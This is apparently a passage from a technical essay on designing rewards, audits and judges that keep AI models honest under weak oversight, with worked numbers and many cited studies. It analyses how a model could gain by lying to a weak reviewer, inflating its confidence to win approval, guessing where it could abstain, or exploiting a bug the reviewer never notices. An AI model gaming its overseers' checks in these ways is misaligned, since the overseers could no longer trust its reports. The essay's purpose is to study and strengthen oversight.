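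With pass rates of 0.51 and 0.49, the top reward would equal the bound. Rates near 0 or 1 with the same separation require a larger top reward, though never more than twice the bound for a pass/fail check. If a reviewer passes 92% of safe code and 90% of faulty code, the top reward would have to be 91.

Under the quadratic score, the margin for honest reporting is proportional to the squared distance between the rows, which here is 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008. A margin of one point therefore requires a multiplier of 1,250. "Safe" then earns 674 after a pass and 574 after a fail, and "faulty" earns 625 either way. Subtracting 574 from every score doesn't affect the choice of report and leaves 100, 0 and 51, so the quadratic score needs roughly twice the range of the best scheme. If the separation halves, the bound on *B* doubles and the multiplier quadruples.

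### Learning from noisy rewards

A bidder can work out the expected value of a bet before accepting it, but training changes a model according to the rewards it actually receives, which are mostly noise when the check is weak.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. The weak reviewer's verdict is almost a coin toss, so a reward that depends on it has a standard deviation of about 0.5, while honest reports average at most 0.02 more than false ones. The average of *n* rewards has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, which falls to 0.02 only when *n* reaches 625. Even then, the sample average for honest reports would fall below the true average for false reports about one time in six. If both averages are estimated from samples, it takes 1,250 reports of each kind for the 0.02 difference to equal one standard error.

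Larger rewards don't solve this, since they scale up the noise as well. They also have to offset the temptation before honest reporting has any advantage. With the scheme above, a top reward of 51 exactly offsets a one-point temptation. Doubling all the payments gives honest reporting a one-point advantage, but it also raises the standard deviation to about 50, so it takes about 2,500 samples for the standard error to fall to one point, the size of that advantage.

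### Repeating the check

The overseer can instead run the check many times on each report. If the results are independent given the state of the code, 2,500 checks produce about 1,300 passes for safe code and 1,250 for faulty code, with a standard deviation of 25. The expected counts are then two standard deviations apart.

Suppose the code counts as passed if it gets more than 1,275 passes. Under this new check, safe code passes about 84% of the time and faulty code about 16%. This raises the separation from 0.02 to 0.68, so a top reward of about 1.5 is enough for a margin of one point. Even 100 reviews would raise the separation to about 0.16 and lower the required top reward to between 6 and 7.

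The table compares three separations, assuming pass rates near one half and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Separation | Smallest top reward for a margin of 1 | Quadratic multiplier for a margin of 1 | Samples for the margin to equal one standard error | Checks to put the states two standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1,250 | 625 | 2,500 |

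If the pass rate is 50% in both states and the results are independent, 2,500 reviews give about 1,250 passes in either state, and no number of reviews would distinguish the two. Repeated reviews also help less when judges make the same mistakes than when their errors are independent.

### Limited liability and risk aversion

Economists reached the same problem by studying bidders and contractors whose losses are capped, a restriction they call *limited liability*. Robert (1991), in *Continuity in auction design*, found that when bidders' types are correlated but their payments are capped, the seller may no longer be able to take the full surplus. Kosmopoulou and Williams (1998), in *The robustness of the independent private value model in Bayesian mechanism design*, consider group decisions that are efficient, balance the budget on average, and leave every member willing to take part. In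 some settings, no honest scheme can achieve this when the members' types are independent. If payments are bounded, it remains impossible when the types are slightly dependent.

The reason is clear from the formulas that Danau and Vinella give for Riordan and Sappington's bets. Suppose a lie is worth *g*, and the winning result has probability *p* for an honest reporter and *p*′ for a liar. The reporter wins *g*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − *p*′) if that result occurs and loses *gp*/(*p* − *p*′) if it doesn't. For a one-point lie and the weak reviewer, the model wins 24 points or loses 26. With the reviewer in the original code example, it wins a third of a point or loses three points.

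Gary-Bobo and Spiegel (2006), in *Optimal state-contingent regulation under limited liability*, turn this into an exact condition. Their regulator can't see how efficient a firm is, but can see events related to its efficiency, such as equipment failures. With two types of firm and two possible events, the regulator does as well as if she knew the firm's type when the largest loss the firm can bear, multiplied by the separation, is big enough. Applied to the overseer's bet, the condition is that

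largest loss × separation / *p* ≥ *g*.

The bet in the original code example had a largest loss of 3.6, a separation of 0.3 and a *p* of 0.9, so it could deter lies worth up to 1.2 points.

When the firm can't bear a large enough loss, the regulator has to let low-cost firms keep some of the profit from their private information. It also has high-cost firms produce less than would be efficient, so that low-cost firms gain less by claiming high costs. An overseer could similarly make less depend on the report. If she released code reported as safe to only a tenth of users at first, and the temptation to lie shrank in proportion, she would need only a tenth of the reward, but code that really was safe would be released more slowly.

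A weak check can still be useful. Demougin and Garvie (1991), in *Contractual Design with Correlated Information under Limited Liability*, find that output and welfare rise steadily as the signal becomes more informative. They also find that a sufficiently responsive signal still allows the ideal outcome if the principal can't take money from the agent, but no signal does if the agent's profit can never be negative. A minimum value for the recorded reward resembles the limit on payments, while a rule that the model must never end up worse off, counting its own costs, resembles the limit on profits.

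With more than two possible results, the overseer can reduce the largest loss by spreading losses across several of them. Gary-Bobo and Spiegel show that the largest loss is smallest under the kind of scheme Riordan and Sappington used, which gives a reward for one result and equal losses for all the others, because the agent cares about the expected loss when choosing a report. Danau and Vinella show that this scheme isn't always best for an intermediate type that both higher and lower types want to imitate. Adding a third payment level, for one of the losing results, can deter one neighbouring type from imitating it without attracting the other, provided the agent can bear the losses.

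A lower limit on rewards can also make an informative signal useless. In *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) point out that an agent who already receives nothing after a bad result can't be paid less for an unfavourable signal. If a program fails its tests and the model's reward is already at the minimum, the reviewer's verdict can't lower it.

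*Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits Robert with showing that full extraction also fails when bidders are risk-averse, even if their losses are not limited. Honest bidders have to take the bets too, and a risk-averse bidder wants compensation for a bet that is fair on average. For small risks, the compensation is roughly proportional to the variance. The bet that just deters a one-point lie has a variance of 1 with the original reviewer and 624 with the weak one. Danau and Vinella note that economists can treat limited liability as an extreme form of risk aversion, since a loss beyond the limit is in effect infinitely bad.

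### Errors in the check table

All these schemes assume that the overseer knows the pass rates. Suppose she uses the payments of 49 and 51, but the model expects the reviewer to pass faulty code 51% of the time instead of 50%. Calling faulty code safe then earns 0.51 × 49 = 24.99 on average, and admitting the fault earns the same, 0.49 × 51 = 24.99. If the model expects a pass rate of 52%, lying earns one point more than admitting the fault, before counting any temptation.

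Larger rewards help only up to a point. If the overseer multiplies the rewards by *k*, a model with faulty code that expects a pass rate of *x* gains *k*(51 − 100*x*) by being honest. With a one-point temptation to lie, the model does at least as well by being honest when *x* is at most 0.50 for *k* = 1, or 0.505 for *k* = 2. As *k* grows, this limit approaches 0.51 but never reaches it. At *x* = 0.52 the rewards themselves favor lying by *k* points, so raising *k* protects the overseer against small errors but makes larger ones more harmful. For any pair of rows, an error of half the separation can eliminate the margin, whatever the size of the rewards.

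Measuring the table that accurately takes a lot of data. To estimate a pass rate near one half to within one percentage point, at two standard errors, the overseer needs the reviewer's verdicts on 10,000 pieces of code of known quality for each state. Even then, she has measured how the reviewer behaves, not how the model expects the reviewer to behave.

Lopomo and colleagues study a designer who knows only that each type's beliefs lie in a set and wants a scheme that works for every belief in that set. In their main example, the designer trusts her estimate of a row with weight 1 − ε, and the remaining weight ε could go to any probabilities. Full extraction remains possible when no type's set contains an average of beliefs drawn from the other types' sets. The two sets first touch when ε is about 0.23 for the original reviewer and just under 0.02 for the weak one.

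Once the sets overlap by more than a single point, the check is useless to this designer. A model in either state could hold any belief in the overlap. For honesty to be best in both states, the two reports must have equal expected rewards at every belief in the overlap. Each expected reward is a straight line in the pass rate, and two lines that meet at two different pass rates are the same line, so the payments for the two reports must be identical. Lopomo and colleagues prove more generally that large enough overlaps force the designer to offer everyone a single contract. If the model also has an incentive to lie in both directions, no scheme works.

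This standard is demanding. An overseer who could tolerate an occasional lie might reasonably rely on her best estimate of the table, and fail only when the estimate was badly wrong. But Lopomo and colleagues also offer an interpretation in which the agent is uncertain and has no single settled belief. A better estimate of the reviewer's record would not remove this uncertainty.

Sampling can replace some of the designer's knowledge. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) considers a seller who learns about the distribution of bidders' values from samples. It argues that critics of Crémer and McLean should focus on how precisely the *bidders* must know that distribution, and on the assumption that bidders will accept any bet that is fair on average. This is only partly reassuring for an overseer, because it is hard to observe what a model expects of a reviewer.

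A weak correlation is hard to exploit when there are few samples. Albert, Conitzer and colleagues show in *Mechanism Design for Correlated Valuations* that a seller who has to estimate the distribution needs a sufficiently high correlation to implement the optimal scheme. *Assessing the Robustness of Cremer-McLean with Automated Mechanism Design* (Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo, 2015) studies bidders whose beliefs don't fully reveal their valuations. As more valuations become consistent with the same beliefs, the best achievable revenue quickly drops to that of an auction with a simple reserve price.

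In their paper on limited correlation, Albert and colleagues suggest making the table smaller by merging several values of the outside signal into one, which gives the seller more data to estimate each remaining entry. But merging columns can never increase the separation between two rows, and often reduces it. For example, if the overseer merges the expert's "fails" and "can't tell", she has a pass/fail check again and can no longer reward honest ignorance as much as knowledge.

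### Are rewards to an AI unlimited?

Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards are free and unbounded, so the overseer can raise the multiplier as far as she needs. Their theorem about models scored against one another's reports depends on this assumption. A multiplier of 1,250 would bankrupt most auctioneers, but an overseer can set it without spending any money.

Problems arise when a training algorithm uses the number. Engineers who train models by reinforcement learning often clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. They may also normalise rewards, for example by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. Both methods help stop a few extreme rewards from destabilising training.

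If training clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the range is 2, and the weak reviewer can support a margin of at most 0.04, whatever payments the overseer chooses. The quadratic payments of 674, 574 and 625 are so poorly scaled that they would all become 1, and the model would have no reason to prefer either report. The bet that wins 24 or loses 26 would win or lose 1, so its expected value for a liar would be zero and the temptation to lie would determine the report.

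Normalising keeps the differences between rewards but cancels the multiplier. Suppose the model receives one point for completing its task, plus a bet with a standard deviation of 25. After normalising, the point for the task is worth about 0.04, and its effect equals one standard error only after about 625 samples. The larger bet costs the overseer no money, but it makes the task harder to learn. And if the temptation comes from an aim the model already has, she has no way to calculate how many points would outweigh it.

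Bergemann and colleagues also use rewards of minus infinity, which in their framework can represent actions the designer forbids. These penalties raise fewer difficulties because an overseer can often block an action instead of setting a large penalty for it, and an honest, obedient model never incurs the penalty. But a model that truthfully reports safe code as safe still loses a bet on the weak reviewer's verdict 48% of the time.

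## Answer keys and random audits

The most informative check is the truth itself, which an answer key reveals for every question and a random audit reveals for some. In the code example, suppose a team of experts can tell for certain whether a program is safe, but has time to examine only a share *q* of the programs that the model calls safe. The team can ignore programs that the model calls faulty, since the model gains nothing by reporting a fault that isn't there.

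### How large a penalty an audit needs

If a lie is worth *g* to the model and a caught lie costs it *L*, a liar loses *qL* on average. Honesty pays when *qL* ≥ *g*, so the penalty must be at least

*L* = *g*/*q*.

For a one-point temptation, the penalty must be 10 if the team audits one in ten reports and 50 if it audits one in fifty. If *q* is zero, as it is for questions that nobody can audit, no penalty is large enough.

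An audit is a check with three results: the team doesn't look, it finds the code safe, or it finds the code faulty. If the audit probability is *q* = 0.02, the row for safe code is (0.98, 0.02, 0) and the row for faulty code is (0.98, 0, 0.02). The separation is 0.02, the same as for the weak reviewer who passes 52% of safe code and 50% of faulty code. Both checks therefore need a range of rewards of at least 50 to offset a one-point temptation. But an honest model loses its bet almost half the time with the weak reviewer, whereas with perfect audits it never incurs the penalty, however large.

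Audits also produce less noise in training than the weak reviewer does. Suppose the penalty is 100, so that lying leaves the model one point worse off on average. The standard deviation of a liar's reward is then 14, and it takes about 200 lies for the standard error to fall to one point, compared with about 2,500 under the weak reviewer. But penalties are rare. A model that lies 50 times has a 36% chance of escaping every audit, and until the first penalty, training only reinforces the lying.

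If the training algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, catching a lie can lower the reward by at most two points, so the team has to audit half of the reports to offset a one-point gain from lying.

### False alarms and honest mistakes

Now suppose that an audit exposes a lie with probability *d* and wrongly flags an honest report as a lie with probability *f*. A penalty of *g*/(*qd*) is enough to deter the lie. But a model that truthfully calls its code safe loses *qfL* on average. If this loss exceeds what the model gains from the report, it will call safe code faulty to avoid an audit.

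The overseer can refund honest models' average loss by adding it to the reward for every report of "safe". Liars receive the refund too, so the penalty has to rise to *g*/(*q*(*d* − *f*)). With *q* = 0.02, *d* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, a one-point temptation requires a penalty of about 56, which falls on one honest report in a thousand. If the overseer halves the audit rate, the penalty doubles but honest models incur it half as often, so their average loss before the refund is *g* × *f*/(*d* − *f*) at any audit rate.

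Answer keys also produce false alarms. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a review of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, which found errors in 6.49% of questions on average and in 57% of the virology questions, though the virology sample was small. If all the virology errors were wrong answers in the key, an honest virology expert would lose at least 1.3 points, before any refund, for every point of temptation that the penalty offset.

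Even a perfect audit reveals only whether the code is safe, and an honest model can be wrong about that. If the model thinks the code is safe with probability *p*, calling it safe gains one point and loses *q*(1 − *p*)*L* on average. With *q* = 0.02 and a penalty of *L* = 50, the model scores higher by saying "safe" whenever *p* is above zero. With a penalty of 500, it should say "safe" only if it is at least 90% sure. The size of the penalty therefore also determines how confident a model has to be before it makes a claim.

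### Grading "I don't know"

Exams work the same way. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that has a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* if it answers, which is better than saying "I don't know" when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). If wrong answers lose no points, the threshold is zero, and the model gains from guessing whenever it has any chance of being right.

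The answer key is then as informative as a check can be, but the grading wastes that information by giving a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance the same score. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and would guess 10 of the rest correctly. It scores 70 if it guesses, with 30 false statements, and 60 if it admits what it doesn't know. Partial credit for admitting ignorance would fix this. On a yes-or-no question like the one in the three-state table, a perfect key allows that credit to be anything between a half, which a guess earns on average, and one.

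*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an analysis led by OpenAI researchers, argues that this kind of grading is why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. It proves that under right/wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, which uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a falsehood.

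Besides grading, they point to an earlier source of errors. When a model first learns from a large body of text, it gets some facts wrong because they follow no pattern. They expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there only once. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know them, but a developer who wants high benchmark scores has a reason not to. A search engine doesn't remove this incentive, since guessing can still raise the score when the search finds nothing.

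Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold *t* to the instructions of existing tests and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9. For 0.75 it is 3 points, although the paper prints 2, which is the deduction for a threshold of two-thirds. They want the threshold stated because a single model can then do best at every threshold. If it is unstated, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty.

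The remedy assumes that models can act on a stated threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this on Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. Without instructions, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below 38.6%. When the experimenters stated a threshold, the model responded to it but gave its own confidence too little weight. A rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold.

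Some newer tests do penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge whose main index scores a wrong answer below an abstention. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't give a correct answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

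A high rate of guessing on questions a model can't answer doesn't necessarily lead to many false statements. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest makes 10 errors per 100 questions, while one that answers 40% correctly and guesses wrong on a fifth of the rest makes 12. Still, the rate ranges from 4% to 59% among leading models, which suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them.

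### Calibration rewards

With a threshold, the overseer learns only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. To learn the confidence itself, she can use the reward that Damani and colleagues tested, which gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the quadratic penalty. When they trained a model this way on mathematics problems, its calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for a model rewarded only for correctness. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 72.7% compared with 72.9%.

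Some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar material. Across six other tests, the model trained on questions about several paragraphs of text had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-only model and 0.40 for the original model before either kind of training. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

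Some proper scores are unsafe to combine with a point for correctness. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model's best answer has an even chance of being right and it honestly reports 50% confidence, its expected total is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores zero. Under the quadratic score, the honest attempt earns 0.25 on average, so it beats the deliberately wrong answer.

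The mathematics of the combined reward describes where training should end up, but later work has found problems during training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that the combined reward lowered accuracy on competition mathematics compared with rewarding correctness alone. When a model is overconfident, the two parts of the reward conflict, because training for accuracy reinforces whatever tends to accompany right answers, including high confidence, while the calibration penalty pushes confidence down.

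Their solution rewards the reasoning for correctness and the stated confidence for calibration, and applies each reward only to its own part of the text. They also compare the confidence with the model's success rate over several attempts at the same question, which is less noisy than a single result. The method reduced the model's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy was as high as under ordinary training and 4.3% better than under the combined reward.

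Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, identify a different obstacle, which is that a model may rarely state low confidence before this kind of training. The three models they examined initially stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does, and the pressure towards any confidence level is proportional to how often the model already states it, so training does very little to teach a model that almost always states 0.95 to state 0.3.

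When Wang and colleagues trained a model with the combined reward, its calibration error fell, but it became no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A model can have a low calibration error even if it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the overseer decide which answers to trust.

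They therefore start by training the model on examples that use the whole confidence scale. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question and the result of that attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong answers 0.3. This initial training improved calibration under all five reward schemes they tried. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combined reward and has the model state its confidence during its reasoning as well as in its answer.

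### Claims of competence

Calibration rewards require an answer key for every training question, and they don't directly reward the model for sounding capable. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies agents who want the highest possible grade and an overseer who can test only some of the agents. Its example is a home exam in which students report their own scores. For a model, the equivalent would be reporting what share of some class of tasks it can do.

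If tests are perfect and penalties unlimited, the overseer can test a tiny share ε of the agents and fine anyone caught lying 2/ε points. A liar then loses two points on average, which is more than any grade is worth. The fine follows the *g*/*q* formula, with an ample margin.

When the penalty is limited, Meir and colleagues use a cutoff. An agent who reports a competence at or below the cutoff receives the cutoff as its grade, with no test. An agent who reports more receives what it claims, or the lowest possible grade if a test exposes a lie. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and the lowest grade is zero. An agent who falsely claims 0.8 stands to gain 0.3 over the cutoff and to lose 0.8 if caught, so the overseer tests anyone making that claim with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, again the temptation divided by the loss. The liar then gets 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 on average, no more than it could have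 had without lying.

Under this scheme, each agent does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and no honest agent receives a grade below its competence. However, weak agents receive higher grades than they deserve. Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme with the same guarantees and the same lowest grade can reduce both the amount of testing and this excess. For the distribution of scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, the overseer could keep the average excess below 5% of the grade by testing 20% of the students, without giving any negative grades. If some agents had no competence at all, she would have to test everyone who claimed any competence to eliminate the excess.

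This depends on the test revealing the agent's exact competence. Suppose a model that can do 80% of tasks says so, and the overseer tests it on ten. About 32% of the time, it will do fewer than eight. If she tests a share ε of models and fines any shortfall 2/ε, this honest model loses 0.64 on average, however small ε is, which reduces its grade from 0.80 to 0.16. If it claimed to do only 50% of tasks, it would rarely fall short and would keep about 0.49. The penalty therefore punishes honest models and gives them an incentive to understate what they can do.

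Using a proper score for the models she tests doesn't solve the problem, because untested models still receive whatever they claim. Meir and colleagues instead choose the test probability and both grades so that they add up to a proper score on average. In their simplest version, an agent that reports *r* faces a test with probability *r*. Without a test, its grade is *r* + ¼. With a test, its grade is twice its test score minus ¾, whatever it reported. For an agent of competence *t*, the expected grade works out as

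¼ + *t*² − (*r* − *t*)²,

which is highest when the report is honest. A model with a competence of 0.8 expects 0.89 if it is honest and 0.85 if it claims to be perfect.

If all levels of competence are equally common, the overseer in this scheme tests half of the agents and gives grades that are too high by an average of a twelfth of the full grade. An unlucky agent can get a grade of −¾. More elaborate versions inflate grades less but need larger penalties. Meir and colleagues conjecture that if grades can't be negative, the overseer can do no better than choose at random between testing everyone and giving everyone full marks.

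### When the report also decides something

An overseer often wants a confidence report to decide whether to let the model act. In *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight*, Lovén (2026) confirms that a model does best by reporting honestly under a proper score alone, but a model that also values approval has a reason to exaggerate. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the overseer can't avoid this conflict by choosing the approval rule more carefully.

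Suppose an overseer must decide whether to approve a model's request to do a task unsupervised. She gains 3 points if the model succeeds, loses 2 if it fails, and gets 0 if she gives the task to a person instead. So she gains on average by approving whenever the chance of success is above 0.4. The model loses the quadratic penalty on its report and gains 0.09 if she approves.

If the overseer approves with a probability equal to the reported confidence, every model exaggerates by the same 0.045 (apart from those close to certainty), and she can subtract it. But this rule approves a model with a 0.2 chance of success about a quarter of the time. If she wants to approve every model above 0.4 and none below it, her probability of approval can't rise in a straight line with the report. Some models then exaggerate more than others, and she can no longer work out each model's true confidence.

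As in the earlier approval example, she can set the bar where the marginal model's penalty for exaggerating equals the value of approval. Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the *reserve report*. The marginal model here has a belief of 0.4, so the reserve is 0.7, where the penalty is (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09, the value of approval. If she set the bar at 0.4 instead, every model with a belief above 0.1 would get through.

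With this escape, models with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7, so the overseer loses accurate reports from them, but her decisions are no worse. She doesn't need to know how common each belief is. She also doesn't need a sudden cutoff, as long as the chance of approval rises steeply enough. In this example, if the chance rises linearly, it has to go from 0 to 1 within 0.15 of the reserve.

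The escape works only if approval isn't worth too much. The marginal model loses at most 0.6² = 0.36 by exaggerating, when it claims certainty. If approval is worth 0.72, no bar keeps out every model below 0.4. The overseer can still separate them by approving only half of the models that claim certainty and no others, which halves the expected value of claiming certainty. But she then turns away half of the models she would like to approve.

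She also has to know how much approval is worth to the model, relative to the score. If it is worth 0.16 and she believes it is worth 0.09, her bar of 0.7 will admit models with beliefs as low as 0.3. Anyone else who uses the reports, such as a doctor reading a triage score, also sees the inflated numbers. If approval is worth 0.09 and the overseer controls the reward, she can make the reports honest by deducting 0.09 whenever she approves, so that approval has no net value to the model. Her own decisions would be no better than with the reserve.

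*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested for this inflation in language models. They ran 540 configurations of an experiment that samples several responses and keeps the best, and confirmed all five of their predictions. They found the same results in two more model families, but caution that their method exaggerates the largest effects. Picking the best of several responses shows which reports a combined reward favours, but not how far training would push a model towards them.

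Lovén and colleagues' model scores every report against what happened, whether or not the overseer approved the action. In practice, if she refuses, nobody may learn whether the action would have succeeded. They cite a 2014 result by Chen and colleagues that deals with this by giving every decision some chance of being chosen and dividing the score by that chance. An overseer who let through one in fifty of the requests she would otherwise refuse would multiply the scores for those requests by 50, just as she would multiply the penalty by 50 if she audited one report in fifty. This makes up for the missing outcomes but doesn't reduce the reporting AI's incentive to seek approval. It also means carrying out some actions that she expects to fail, which is acceptable in a test environment but hard to justify with real users.

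## Judges weaker than the model they grade

An overseer without an answer key often has a judge (a person or another model) read each answer and pass or fail it, as the reviewer does in the code example. Judges are practical to use on every answer, but they make mistakes, especially when they have less knowledge than the model they grade.

### A judge's value in one number

Suppose a judge passes a share *a* of good answers and a share *b* of bad ones.

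| Answer | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good | *a* | 1 − *a* |
| Bad | *b* | 1 − *b* |

The determinant of a two-by-two table is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two. Here it is *a*(1 − *b*) − *b*(1 − *a*), which simplifies to *a* − *b*. Statisticians call this difference in pass rates Youden's index, or *J*. For the reviewer who passes 90% of safe code and 60% of faulty code, *J* is 0.3. The separation between the two rows is the absolute value of *J*.

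If *J* is zero, the rows are identical, so no reward based on the verdict can help. A judge can be accurate and still have this problem. If 80% of answers are good, a judge that passes everything is right 80% of the time, but its *J* is zero.

*J* is negative when the judge passes bad answers more often than good ones. Suppose a hurried reviewer passes 40% of safe programs, which tend to be long, and 60% of faulty ones, which look simpler. If the overseer gives a point for each pass, faulty programs average 0.6 points and safe ones 0.4. The scheme favors faulty code because the overseer has the sign of *J* wrong. An overseer who knew the sign could give the point for each fail instead, and the verdict would be as useful as one with a *J* of 0.2.

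*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the errors that automatic graders make. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) measures the error rates of two reward models, which are models trained to score answers. The table shows some of the error rates from both papers and the *J* they imply.

| Judge and task | Bad answers passed | Good answers failed | *J* |
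|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, competition maths | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, same maths problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, school maths | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, school maths | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| Weak model judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak model judge, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

These figures depend on which bad answers the judges saw and how those answers were identified as bad. El Mansouri and colleagues created bad answers by changing numbers in correct solutions, and these errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes. In the last two rows, the weak judge was graded against a panel of stronger models, so any mistakes it shared with the panel don't count as errors.

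### Removing the judge's bias from a score

An overseer who knows both pass rates can adjust her payments so that, on average, the model earns what it would have earned if she had known the truth. Suppose she would pay *S*₁ for a given report if she knew the answer was good and *S*₀ if she knew it was bad. She needs one payment for a pass and one for a fail that satisfy

*aR*(pass) + (1 − *a*)*R*(fail) = *S*₁

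*bR*(pass) + (1 − *b*)*R*(fail) = *S*₀.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *J* × (*R*(pass) − *R*(fail)) = *S*₁ − *S*₀. The two payments must therefore differ by (*S*₁ − *S*₀)/*J*, and solving for each gives

*R*(pass) = ((1 − *b*)*S*₁ − (1 − *a*)*S*₀)/*J*

*R*(fail) = (*aS*₀ − *bS*₁)/*J*.

In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) took this correction from machine learning research on mislabelled data. They show that the corrected score is strictly proper if the original is, because the correction leaves every report's expected score unchanged.

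Suppose the model reports an 80% chance that its code is safe, and the score is one minus the quadratic penalty. If the overseer knew the truth, she would give 0.96 for safe code and 0.36 for faulty code. Using the original reviewer, she gives 1.16 for a pass and −0.84 for a fail. The average score is then 0.9 × 1.16 − 0.1 × 0.84 = 0.96 for safe code and 0.6 × 1.16 − 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.36 for faulty code. The method works for any *S*₁ and *S*₀, so she could also use it to correct the combined reward for accuracy and calibration that Damani and colleagues used.

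When *J* is negative, the formulas reverse the payments. The weak reviewer has a *J* of 0.02, so the payments for the same report would have to differ by 30 points instead of two. The variance of the payments is proportional to 1/*J*².

The correction also assumes that, given the truth, the verdict doesn't depend on anything else the model knows. Suppose the model knows its code has a bug that this reviewer never notices, so she passes the code 90% of the time, as she does safe code. The model then earns an average of 1 for saying the code is certainly safe and 0 for saying it is certainly faulty. The correction rewards lying here because it uses the reviewer's average record, which doesn't apply to this bug.

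### Training on the judge's verdicts

An overseer can also reward the answer itself instead of a report, giving the model a point whenever the judge passes the answer. When the judge is a set of tests or an answer checker, developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In GRPO, a popular algorithm for RLVR, the model answers each question several times. GRPO subtracts the average reward for that question's answers from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

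Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does when the judge makes random errors. Suppose a share *p* of the model's answers to a question are bad. If good answers earn *a* on average and bad ones *b*, and *J* = *a* − *b*, then the group average is *a* − *pJ*. Good answers score *pJ* above this average and bad ones (1 − *p*)*J* below it, so training makes bad answers rarer if *J* is positive and more common if it is negative. In the simplest version of their model, *p* falls at a rate proportional to *Jp*²(1 − *p*)²/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

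They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts at each. They flipped correct verdicts at random to set the error rate, and ran each condition five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on its first attempt. The table shows the share it solved after 1,410 training steps.

| *J* | Bad answers passed | Good answers failed | Problems solved |
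|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model learned even from very unreliable verdicts as long as *J* was positive, but it lost almost all of its ability when *J* was only slightly below zero.

Rad and colleagues predict that when *J* is positive, errors slow learning but don't change its final result, so a *J* of 0.5 would roughly double the training needed. Their runs were too short to confirm this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on two smaller Qwen models with school maths problems, and found that the accuracy gap persisted even with far more computation. Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with this penalty,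 a noisy judge leaves the model permanently less accurate, because the noise weakens the reward relative to the penalty.

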